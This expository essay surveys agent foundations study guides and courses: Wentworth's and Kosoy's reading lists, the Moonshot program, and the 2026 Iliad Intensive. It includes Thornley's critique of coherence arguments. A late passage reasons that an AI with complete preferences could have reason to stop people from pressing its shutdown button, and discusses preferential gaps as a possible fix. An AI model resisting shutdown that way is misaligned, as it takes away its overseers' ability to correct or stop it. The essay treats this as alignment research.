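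BlueDot had far more participants, and its co-founder said that about 75 to 80 per cent of them finished the course, meaning they attended all eight discussions, compared with around 20 per cent for large open online courses. The co-founder was quoting from memory, and BlueDot's participants had gone through an application. The figure covers the whole course, so it doesn't show what anyone learned in the optional week on agent foundations. The co-founder admits that people take such a course because they are already interested, so nobody can know what they would have done without it.

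The rest of the evidence is testimony. Leong described how the obstacles looked from outside, and the main reply gave an impression of MIRI's yields without a count. Both may well be right. A better comparison would be fairly easy to make. Altair has a list of applicants who were turned down only because their interests lay elsewhere in the field, and someone could ask them what they did next.

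## Study guides written after MIRI stopped updating its own

John Wentworth, who had also written the main reply to Leong, was the independent researcher whose advice MIRI recommended in June 2022. Wentworth's own reading list, the *Study Guide* (2021), is very different from MIRI's. It has 25 entries on what to learn for research on agency and alignment, and 17 shorter ones for people who want to work on hard technical problems of any kind. The entries include cell biology, control theory, economics and robotics. There are none for logic or decision theory, which fill much of MIRI's guide.

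### Wentworth's reasons for studying so much

Wentworth argues that if the obviously relevant tools were enough to explain agency, it wouldn't still be a mystery. Researchers will therefore need ideas from other fields, and they can't know in advance which ones, so he prefers breadth to depth. A first course in a subject introduces its questions and tools, and someone who forgets the details will at least know what to look up.

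Since almost anything might turn out to be useful, a student needs some way of choosing what to study. Wentworth suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. His other rule is to "be able to model anything", so students who couldn't describe some system mathematically even in principle should study a field that has good tools for it. The course that made the most difference to him was differential equations, which took him from being able to model a few isolated things to being able to model all but a few.

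The rule also helps a researcher who suspects that agents resemble something else, such as a market, and wants to make the comparison precise. In one exercise from the *Study Guide*, any number of economists meet in a bar to trade. Each brings some goods and has their own utility function, and the student must work out who ends up with what.

Suppose one economist has 6 apples, another has 3 loaves of bread, and each values a basket at √(apples × loaves). Each will spend half their wealth on apples and half on bread. If a loaf costs p apples, the first economist keeps 3 apples and the second buys 1.5p. Demand for apples equals the supply when 3 + 1.5p = 6, so a loaf costs 2 apples, and each economist ends up with 3 apples and 1.5 loaves.

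Solving the general case takes much more mathematics. Wentworth thinks a successful theory of agency will very likely involve something like a market. He told a commenter that if a person is well described as a collection of smaller agents, it makes sense to use market models for that person's decisions.

Much of the guide is practical advice about courses. Wentworth often skipped prerequisites, and he audited half a dozen courses at universities he had no connection with by walking in on the first day and sitting down. He suggests working through a book or a set of lectures before the semester starts, so that the class is a second exposure. He himself needed three textbooks and four courses to learn linear algebra and linear systems.

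He tells students to avoid the core real analysis courses, which he considers mostly useless except as practice in writing proofs. He recommends learning convex optimisation, the study of problems where any low point is the lowest point, because he expects it to become as standard as linear algebra.

Most of this took him five or six years, starting in high school. He doubted that anyone could cut more than a year or two from that without better study materials, though he thought it plausible that some people could go twice as fast outside college. He also said that nobody needs to study all of it, and that the advice is only for students who aren't struggling with a normal course load.

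### What readers added, and what they doubted

One commenter called the list "legitimately too big" and advised newcomers to find established mentors instead. The commenter thought that Wentworth was more or less telling readers to put together their own doctoral programme, and that this is best done with peers and advisers. Another wanted readers to study one or two small topics in extreme depth, because some changes of perspective come only after the basics.

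Others suggested subjects to add. Wentworth accepted cryptography, which a reader had also wanted on Helm's list. He said the concepts of logic matter but proving everything carefully is extremely tedious. This view suits his own research better than MIRI's, since a reader who knows only the concepts can't check the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem.

The commenter also made a more technical objection to Wentworth's claim that people can deduce causes from correlations when there are more than two variables. Two causal effects can cancel out, and some processes work to make them cancel. In a house with a thermostat, for example, cold weather lowers the indoor temperature but also makes the furnace run more, which raises it again. If the thermostat works well, the furnace and the indoor temperature show almost no correlation, although one strongly affects the other. This exception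 matters to people who study agents, because agents typically try to keep something steady.

An undergraduate asked how to get a feel for the mathematics of agency. One person replied that it was "not even an identifiable field yet". Wentworth recommended reading "Embedded Agency" and thinking about how you would calculate what an *E. coli* bacterium believes and wants, given a complete physical description of it. The question may be the most useful suggestion on the page for a beginner, who can start on it immediately and will soon find out which tools are missing.

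In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, written later the same month, Wentworth advises people with a broad technical background to decide what the field's most important problems are and how they would solve them, explain their reasoning publicly on LessWrong, and then apply for a grant. He admits that nobody knows the right combination of background knowledge.

Four years after the study guide came out, a reader returned to say that they had studied roughly what was on it and enjoyed having the toolkit. They added that it was not yet clear whether the toolkit worked for improving the world.

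### Kosoy's reading list

When someone asked Wentworth about computational learning theory, he replied that, as far as he knew, the field had never produced a practically useful result. Vanessa Kosoy has based her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, on it.

Learning theory studies how much experience a learner needs before it can rely on what it has learned. Suppose a learner has 1,000 possible rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms, one of which is perfect. It sees 100 randomly chosen mushrooms with the right answers, and adopts any rule that gets all 100 right. A rule that is wrong more than 10 per cent of the time has a chance of less than 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, of passing this test. Even if all 999 other rules are this inaccurate, the chance that any of them passes is under 3 per cent. Before seeing the mushrooms, the learner therefore has at least a 97 per cent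 chance of ending up with a rule that is right at least 90 per cent of the time.

A neural network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers could represent up to 2^32,000,000 rules, so by the same calculation it would need more than 200 million examples. Real networks of that size often learn from far fewer, which may be what Wentworth had in mind.

Kosoy wants the theory for a different purpose, arguing in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that alignment is a small target, so designers who don't understand some significant aspect of their AI will probably miss it. The agenda starts from AIXI as a simplistic model of an ideal agent. One of its main ideas, infra-Bayesianism, is meant for an agent too small to model its whole world. The agent considers a range of probabilities and chooses the action with the best worst case.

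In the umbrella example, a dry walk with free hands was worth 10, carrying the umbrella 8 and a soaking 0. If the agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 5 and 60 per cent, leaving the umbrella could be worth as little as 4, so it takes the umbrella. If the range is 5 to 15 per cent, leaving the umbrella is worth at least 8.5, so the agent leaves it at home.

Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) begins with eight textbooks on general mathematics and theoretical computer science, followed by seven on the theory of AI. For 12 of these 15 books, she names the chapters or parts that matter most. The AI textbook that Soares and the home programmer had argued about is included for one chapter, on making decisions whose effects unfold over time. A lecture and six papers on the theory of reinforcement learning come next.

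The agent foundations section comes only after that. Its general works are "Embedded Agency" and Yudkowsky and Soares's "Functional Decision Theory", which Kosoy follows with material on her own agenda. Logical induction, perhaps MIRI's best-known result, is among the five bonus items at the end.

Kosoy had been sending the list to people privately because she thought it wasn't good enough to publish. She warns that many of the entries may not be the best sources and she hasn't read all of them cover to cover. At the 70 hours per textbook that Soares averaged in 2013, reading all 15 in full would take about 1,050 hours, so her choice of chapters saves a lot of time. She has since said that she keeps the list "more or less up-to-date" and uses it with the people she mentors in the MATS programme, which gives her a better reason to maintain it than MIRI had after its own researchers stopped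 using theirs.

### Lectures and mentorship

Kosoy also recorded lectures on her programme for her MATS scholars. She posted them in October 2024 as *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*, with an apology for the sound quality.

In early 2025 Gergely and Kōshin announced a six-week course in learning theory for people with the mathematical skill of a university mathematics major. Gergely, who had worked with Kosoy for two years, was to give the lectures. Each week had an hour of lectures, an hour of discussion and about two hours of problems. Participants paid $200 and got back $25 for each week they attended, plus the remaining $50 for finishing. Applicants had to answer two questions, one fairly easy and one hard.

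The organisers had worked backwards from a set of problems that Gergely wrote for a workshop in 2024, and they eventually wanted to teach everything needed to solve them. A teacher can plan this way after settling on one researcher's programme, but not for agent foundations as a whole.

In October 2025, Kosoy posted *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, a recorded series with homework and notes for people who needed to catch up before doing research on her agenda. The organisers had no plans to run the series again.

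*Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, February 2025) offered two to four people a paid summer of research with weekly video calls and a two-week workshop. Kosoy expected a typical applicant to be a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science. She didn't ask for credentials, but applicants needed experience proving original theorems and had to sit a mathematics test. Familiarity with the subjects on her reading list was only a bonus.

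Participants would choose a project from Kosoy's list. A typical project was to explain an existing idea from the agenda in more detail or more rigorously, perhaps proving some basic results. This is a sensible first project because the newcomer doesn't have to find a good question and someone who knows the subject will read the answer, though it gives no practice in choosing questions.

Interest was modest, and Kosoy asked readers what had put them off. She then cancelled the programme for lack of funding and directed people to the PIBBSS fellowship. In January 2026 she invited applications to work with her at PIBBSS that summer, on nearly the same terms. According to *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, one scholar she had mentored in the Winter 2022 group went on to a long-term position working on the agenda.

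### The Moonshot guides

In 2025, AI-Plans, a small group that runs AI safety events, tried a much faster approach with its five-week Moonshot Alignment Program. According to the program's *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*, teams would spend at least ten hours a week on the hard part of alignment, with Abram Demski and Cole Wyeth among the mentors. Each track would have its own research guide. Applicants for the agent foundations tracks would answer timed multiple-choice questions on theoretical computer science, probability and decision theory.

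The Moonshot Alignment Program's *Agent Foundations Theory research guide* recommends that beginners start with whichever of five fundamental problems suits their background. Its method is to propose a simple mathematical definition of something like "wanting" or "preference", test its properties, check whether a human brain could plausibly work that way, and question one's assumptions. MIRI's guide had no such check against the brain. The check gives newcomers a real system to compare a definition with, although a definition that fails it might still describe an AI system.

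The program's *Applied Agent Foundations research guide* has them find a promising theory that nobody has implemented, learn the mathematics it needs, write a working version and test it. In the guide, "agent" means a mathematical construct with provable properties, such as AIXI or a logical inductor, not a chatbot that can use tools. Nobody can run AIXI, so a team that chose it would have to build an approximation and find out which of AIXI's proven properties it kept. In 2014, the home programmer had urged MIRI to think about this kind of simplification.

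Both are good tasks, but five weeks at ten hours a week is 50 hours, less than Soares spent on an average textbook. The program also went badly. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organiser's account, reports that 298 people signed up and about 15 took part. The program started two weeks late, partly because the organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and found nobody else able to give it.

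The guides caused delays too. The organiser had expected a high-level guide to be fairly easy, but even the more technical members of the team first had to read a great deal and learn more mathematics. Next time, the organiser would begin with just a reading list and links to existing material, including a set of exercises on infra-Bayesianism, and ask experienced researchers for help earlier. RAISE's founder had reached much the same view about using existing materials.

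Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that builds resources for the field, takes another approach in its guide, *Agent Foundations for Superintelligence-Robust Alignment*. *Self-study*, a directory of AI safety courses and reading lists, describes it as a guide to a "cluster of thought". People in this cluster expect alignment to hold up for superintelligence only if it rests on well-specified proposals and strong theory. The guide therefore introduces newcomers to one position in a debate, and they can weigh that position before deciding whether to learn the mathematics.

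### The same subject in different guides

Wentworth wants readers to take a full course in probability and then read at least chapters 1 to 4 and 20 of Jaynes, whose book MIRI also recommends. Jaynes teaches how to reason from incomplete information. For example, suppose one of eleven machines is faulty, and a third of its parts are defective, compared with a sixth of the parts from the others. If you test parts from one machine picked at random, each defective part doubles the odds that it is the faulty machine. Four defective parts in a row raise those odds from 1 to 10 to 16 to 10.

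Kosoy instead assigns Richard Durrett's graduate textbook, especially chapters 4 to 6, which cover random processes such as martingales. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If a gambler with $3 bets a dollar at a time until reaching $10 or going broke, the expected final amount is still $3, so the chance of reaching $10 is 30 per cent. Such arguments help prove what a learner will do in the long run, while Jaynes is more useful for deciding what to believe now.

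Wentworth and Kosoy recommend the same information theory textbook for different reasons. Kosoy picks out the second chapter, which defines the basic quantities. Wentworth uses the book as a reference, mainly for its chapters on betting and investment.

### Broad study or one researcher's programme

Someone who follows Wentworth's guide may spend years on subjects that never help with agency, and then has to find a research problem alone. Much of what they learn would be useful in other jobs, though. Wentworth himself was a data scientist before becoming an independent researcher. The guide is also less general than its breadth suggests, since he says it largely reflects his own path and is useful for people who want to do his sort of research.

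Kosoy can offer problems that are ready to work on, and in a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she writes that there are still more of them than researchers. But a newcomer who takes this path depends on her time and on funding, which ran out in 2025. She also calls her agenda the "last best chance" of solving the technical problem and considers other agendas useful mostly when researchers can combine them with hers. If she is wrong, her students will still know complexity theory and reinforcement learning, but they may have little use for infra-Bayesianism elsewhere.

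For someone who already knows the mathematics, Kosoy's path seems better, because it leads to a definite problem and possibly to a mentor within months. A student just starting university doesn't have to choose yet, because both lists include probability, information theory, game theory and the study of which problems computers can solve efficiently, which would take up a good part of a degree.

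## The Iliad Intensive, a taught course of 2026

From April 2026, newcomers who knew the mathematics but didn't want to commit to one researcher's programme could take the Iliad Intensive, a month-long, full-time course first held in London. Iliad is an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment that also runs the conference where agent foundations researchers meet. In its February *Announcement*, Iliad promised a broad introduction to technical alignment, which strong participants could follow with a mentored research fellowship.

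The course had 20 modules, one for each working day. Participants worked from ten until six, with about 6.5 hours of learning a day after breaks. The organisers thought this was near the limit of how long most people can concentrate. Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants and gave each participant $5,000 for travel and housing, plus office space, lunch and dinner. About 20 people contributed to the materials.

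The format could vary from day to day. The organisers tried lectures, reading sessions, discussions, mathematics exercises and coding, with people working alone or in pairs. Their early impression was that participants liked the exercises, the coding and the variety.

### Whom the course was for

Iliad wanted people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and also looked for research experience. In practice the April course was easier to get into than this sounds. One person who had taken two calculus courses and one in probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, learned that they would probably have got in. A college student with no research experience and no previous job asked what to put on a CV, and was advised to list courses and any technical books they had read. Someone else asked whether a physics degree and some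 proof-based courses would be enough. The answer on Iliad's announcement page was yes, because "Claude can fill in the rest". Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic.

The technical prerequisites are deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory, and some theoretical computer science. Helm mentioned deep learning only as an afterthought in 2013. Logic and set theory, which came first in Soares's guide, aren't on Iliad's list, although participants meet Löb's theorem during the course.

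On 11 May, *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) released what the contributors had written for the April course. The release was meant to tell people what the course was, get feedback, and help others study independently. Each module has learning outcomes, prerequisites, the main content, a fast track, and suggestions for learning more. Some also have a guide to how the April teachers taught it. Many exercises come with solutions, which neither MIRI's research guide nor "Embedded Agency" offered.

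### A day on ideal agents

The Idealised Agency module has two parts. In the first, participants study AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, through exercises based on the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They define the agent, prove that a best policy exists for it, and finish with three results about how well it learns.

One of these results is that AIXI's predictions converge on the truth about its environment. Suppose, as a simple case, that the environment is deterministic and the agent starts by giving the correct hypothesis a weight of 1/1,024. Like any Bayesian reasoner, it then never gives its whole sequence of observations a probability below 1/1,024. That probability at least halves each time the agent gives a probability of one half or less to what it sees next. Since 1,024 is 2^10, this can happen at most ten times, however long the agent runs.

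The result applies only to the actions the agent takes. If it believes opening a certain door would be disastrous, it will leave the door shut and may never find out that it was wrong. Another of the three results is that AIXI learns to perform well, but only in environments where learning is possible. Suppose there are two identical doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to permanent misery. No agent can learn which to choose, because it can't go back after its first mistake.

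The second part is about preferences. Participants study which assumptions allow someone to describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, with expected utility, or with a total of future rewards in which later rewards count for less. For expected utility, the assumptions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. They concern lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached:

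- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when both lotteries otherwise give Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

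A good exercise is to use the axioms to find the numbers in the umbrella example, where a dry walk with free hands was worth 10, carrying the umbrella 8 and a soaking 0. The 10 and the 0 are a choice of scale, like the 100 and the 0 on a Celsius thermometer. To find the 8, we can offer the agent a gamble that has probability p of a dry walk with free hands and otherwise ends in a soaking. The axioms imply that exactly one p makes the agent indifferent between this gamble and carrying the umbrella. If p is 80 per cent, the umbrella is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

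When the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home is the same kind of gamble, with p equal to 70 per cent. That is less than 80 per cent, so the agent takes the umbrella. The agent doesn't need to represent any numbers internally, because its choices between lotteries are enough to determine them.

Participants also explore what happens without some of the axioms. Continuity, for example, fails for an agent that always minimises its chance of dying and considers money only to break ties. It prefers $2 to $1, and $1 to death, but it will never accept any added chance of death to get $2 instead of a certain $1. Suppose death has a utility of 0, $1 a utility of 100, and $2 a utility of 101. A gamble with one chance in a thousand of death, and $2 otherwise, is then worth about 100.9, so an agent with these utilities would accept it over the certain $1. Lowering the utility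 of $2 doesn't help, because as long as it stays above that of $1, the gamble will still be worth more when the risk is small enough. The agent obeys the other three axioms, but its choices can't be described as maximising expected utility.

### Six topics in one day

The Agent Foundations module starts from the problem that people need to reason about superintelligent agents before any exist, without yet being able to learn from mistakes. The first of its six topics covers coherence arguments, which are meant to show that a sufficiently capable agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, and the complete class theorem, which people often cite to support them.

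In the theorem, a policy is dominated if another policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. A policy is not dominated exactly when there is a way to assign every circumstance a positive probability that makes the policy the best choice. Suppose a walker can also wear a leaky raincoat, which is worth 8.5 on a dry day and 3 in the rain. The coat is better than the umbrella only if the chance of rain is less than 1 in 11, and better than going without either only if it is more than 1 in 3. Both can't be true, so the coat is never the best choice, and the theorem implies that some policy dominates it. One such policy is tossing a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which is worth 9 on average on a dry day and 4 on a wet one, more than the coat in both cases.

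The next two topics are the Löbian obstacle, and tiling agents together with Vingean reflection. Logical induction, the fourth, treats probabilities as prices in a market. For example, there might be a ticket for each distant digit of pi that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. If these tickets kept selling for 20 cents, a trader could make more and more money by selling them, since only about one in ten would pay out. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, an estimate that Gaifman's theory couldn't give.

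The fifth topic is updateless and functional decision theory. In functional decision theory, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in copies of the agent. The last topic is the thermodynamics of optimisation, which uses ideas from physics to study systems that push the world towards particular states.

Much of this comes from MIRI's technical agenda, and most of the rest appears elsewhere in the course. Value learning has become a day on the theory of learning rewards from human behaviour, and realistic world-models a day on world models, but corrigibility has no day of its own.

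If the teachers divided the day equally, each topic would get about 65 minutes. That is enough time to see why a trader could profit from bad estimates of the digits of pi, but not to prove that a logical inductor exists. Someone who hasn't taken a logic course would also have to accept part of the Löbian obstacle on trust.

Earlier courses gave the subject less time. BlueDot's *Unit 7* allowed 2 hours and 50 minutes for four resources, on embedded agency, logical induction, Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets. Iliad's participants had more than twice as long, and had already spent days on Solomonoff induction, reinforcement learning and AIXI. By the end of the day on agent foundations, they could probably say which problem they wanted to work on and might have solved a few exercises about it, but they would still have needed weeks of study before starting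 on most of these problems.

### The missing axiom

The materials contain a short version of the coherence argument. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with C, it pays to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and ends up with C again, three pennies poorer. The conclusion is that any agent that reliably avoids such losses "must behave as if it has consistent preferences representable by a utility function".

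A commenter under Iliad's release post, evidently the philosopher Elliott Thornley, was surprised to see this, and surprised that the course didn't refer to his own post on the subject. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley had argued that people in AI safety had been repeating a mistake for about fifteen years. They believed mathematicians had proved that an agent must either behave like an expected utility maximiser or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none showed this.

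Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that people with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The raincoat example made this assumption by using numbers, since any two things with numbers attached can be compared.

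The argument about cycles doesn't establish the completeness axiom. Thornley asks readers to imagine choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they had been indifferent, the extra dollar would have made them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this missing preference a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences, which expected utility can't describe.

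An agent with a gap seems easy to exploit. Suppose it has the egg and the dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it might trade them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it might then trade the album for the egg, losing a dollar for nothing.

But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that the agent can avoid the loss with a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. If it knows in advance which trades are coming and can think ahead, and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy never makes it act against a preference.

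This defence works less well for an agent with cyclic preferences. For an agent with a gap, the plan only breaks ties. An agent with cyclic preferences could also make a plan and stick to it, but Thornley points out that at some step the plan would require it to choose something it likes less.

### The argument about the argument

In the comments on Thornley's 2023 post, one critic compared such an agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley replied that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. The critic asked for a concrete example of an agent that was incoherent but not dominated, and said that an agent is also dominated when it passes up free money. Someone else replied that an agent with no preference between an apple and a banana would still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000.

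Another commenter thought that Thornley had replaced one assumption with several, since the agent now had to know about future trades, plan ahead and follow a particular policy. The commenter added that an agent with one gap hardly differs from a utility maximiser. Thornley accepted the first point but said that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that one with many might behave very differently.

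Vanessa Kosoy said the argument Thornley attacked was a "weak man", a poor version of a view that has better defences. Thornley replied that the argument had long been prominent on LessWrong. The Iliad materials support Thornley here, because their contributors were still using the argument in 2026.

A commenter who replied to Thornley under the release post agreed that the point was true and important, but thought people find coherence arguments convincing for a simpler reason, which is that the axioms fit many of the tasks people care about. A company usually prefers more profit to less, and a funder may explicitly aim for the highest expected impact per dollar. In such cases there are no gaps. This is a good reason to study expected utility, but it depends on the task, while the passage in the materials is about any agent that avoids exploitation.

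Thornley is right about the logic. An agent that has a preferential gap and follows the policy avoids these losses, and no utility function describes it. Restricting the passage to agents with complete preferences would easily correct it. Participants already study the axioms, and what follows from dropping them, in the module on ideal agents. Finding an unexploitable agent that has no utility function would make a good exercise for the next day.

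The mistake can make a promising line of research look impossible. Suppose people want an AI system that won't resist being shut down. If the system's preferences are complete, and it is exactly indifferent between being shut down and carrying out some plan, it must prefer any better plan to being shut down. It would then have a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If its preferences have a gap, the system can lack a preference between shutdown and either plan, and so have no reason to give up anything to keep running.

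MIRI looked for a shutdownable agent in 2015 and didn't find one. Thornley thinks this was because MIRI believed coherence arguments and considered only agents with complete preferences. Thornley proposes agents that prefer one outcome to another only if they run for the same length of time in both. Nobody knows yet whether developers can train useful agents of this kind. The person who replied to Thornley asked for examples of such agents doing real work well, and Thornley has described experiments in a simple setting. But a newcomer who learned from the course that every unexploitable agent has a utility function would have little reason to look at the proposal.

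Teachers can hardly avoid contested claims in a field without a paradigm. Researchers also disagree about the Löbian obstacle, but mostly about whether it matters for real AI systems, and a student can study the theorem without taking a side. In the coherence passage, however, the disputed step is part of the reasoning, so a student is likely to mistake it for settled mathematics.

### Feedback and later courses

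According to the organisers, the April participants liked the course overall, recommended it to others, and mostly thought it would be hard to find anything similar elsewhere. They also gave plenty of criticism, and the organisers acknowledged that the teaching was not always as good as they had hoped and that some participants doubted the choice of topics. Uneven teaching isn't surprising in a new course that changes subject daily and depends on so many contributors. The doubts about topics are harder to address, because a participant who came for agent foundations would have spent most of the month on other things.

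Iliad planned to add, remove and revise modules for later courses, and to publish the materials on a website and keep them up to date. MIRI had also promised to update its research guide regularly. Iliad has a better reason to follow through, because it has to teach from the materials again every few weeks.

The organisers originally planned to run the course every second month. The next one was due to start in London on 6 June. For August they arranged a faster version in Berkeley, straight after Iliad's conference. It lasted three weeks, so at one module per working day it would have had to omit five of the April modules. Iliad then scheduled four-week courses in London in September, Berkeley in October and London in November. It said it would select applicants on their estimated mathematical strength. It had earlier hoped to take up to 30 people at a time if there were enough good applicants.

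Iliad also added autumn places on its fellowship. It explained that "timelines are short" (Iliad, 2026), meaning that very powerful AI might arrive soon, so the field needed new people quickly. MIRI's leaders had a similar expectation but drew nearly the opposite conclusion when they gave up on agent foundations. Both conclusions can be reasonable, because most of Iliad's modules cover other subjects and its graduates don't have to work on agent foundations.

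### The notes without the teachers

The best evidence that people can use the notes elsewhere comes from Dovetail, Altair's research group. By July, a commenter on Iliad's release post had put them on the recommended reading list for Dovetail's newest fellowship, and reported that people "really liked it". But Dovetail's fellows have a mentor, and Altair chooses them partly for their mathematics, so their experience doesn't show how well the notes would work for somebody studying alone.

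Such a reader would still be much better off than Soares was in 2013. They can check their answers against the solutions, and each module lists its prerequisites. An AI model can now point out the kind of small mistake that held Soares up, and can check a proof that differs from the one in the notes.

The notes are less useful for learning which ideas to trust. A participant in London could ask a teacher whether an agent needs a utility function, and might hear the example of the egg and the wedding album. Someone reading alone would have to notice the missing axiom unaided or happen to read the comments under the release post.
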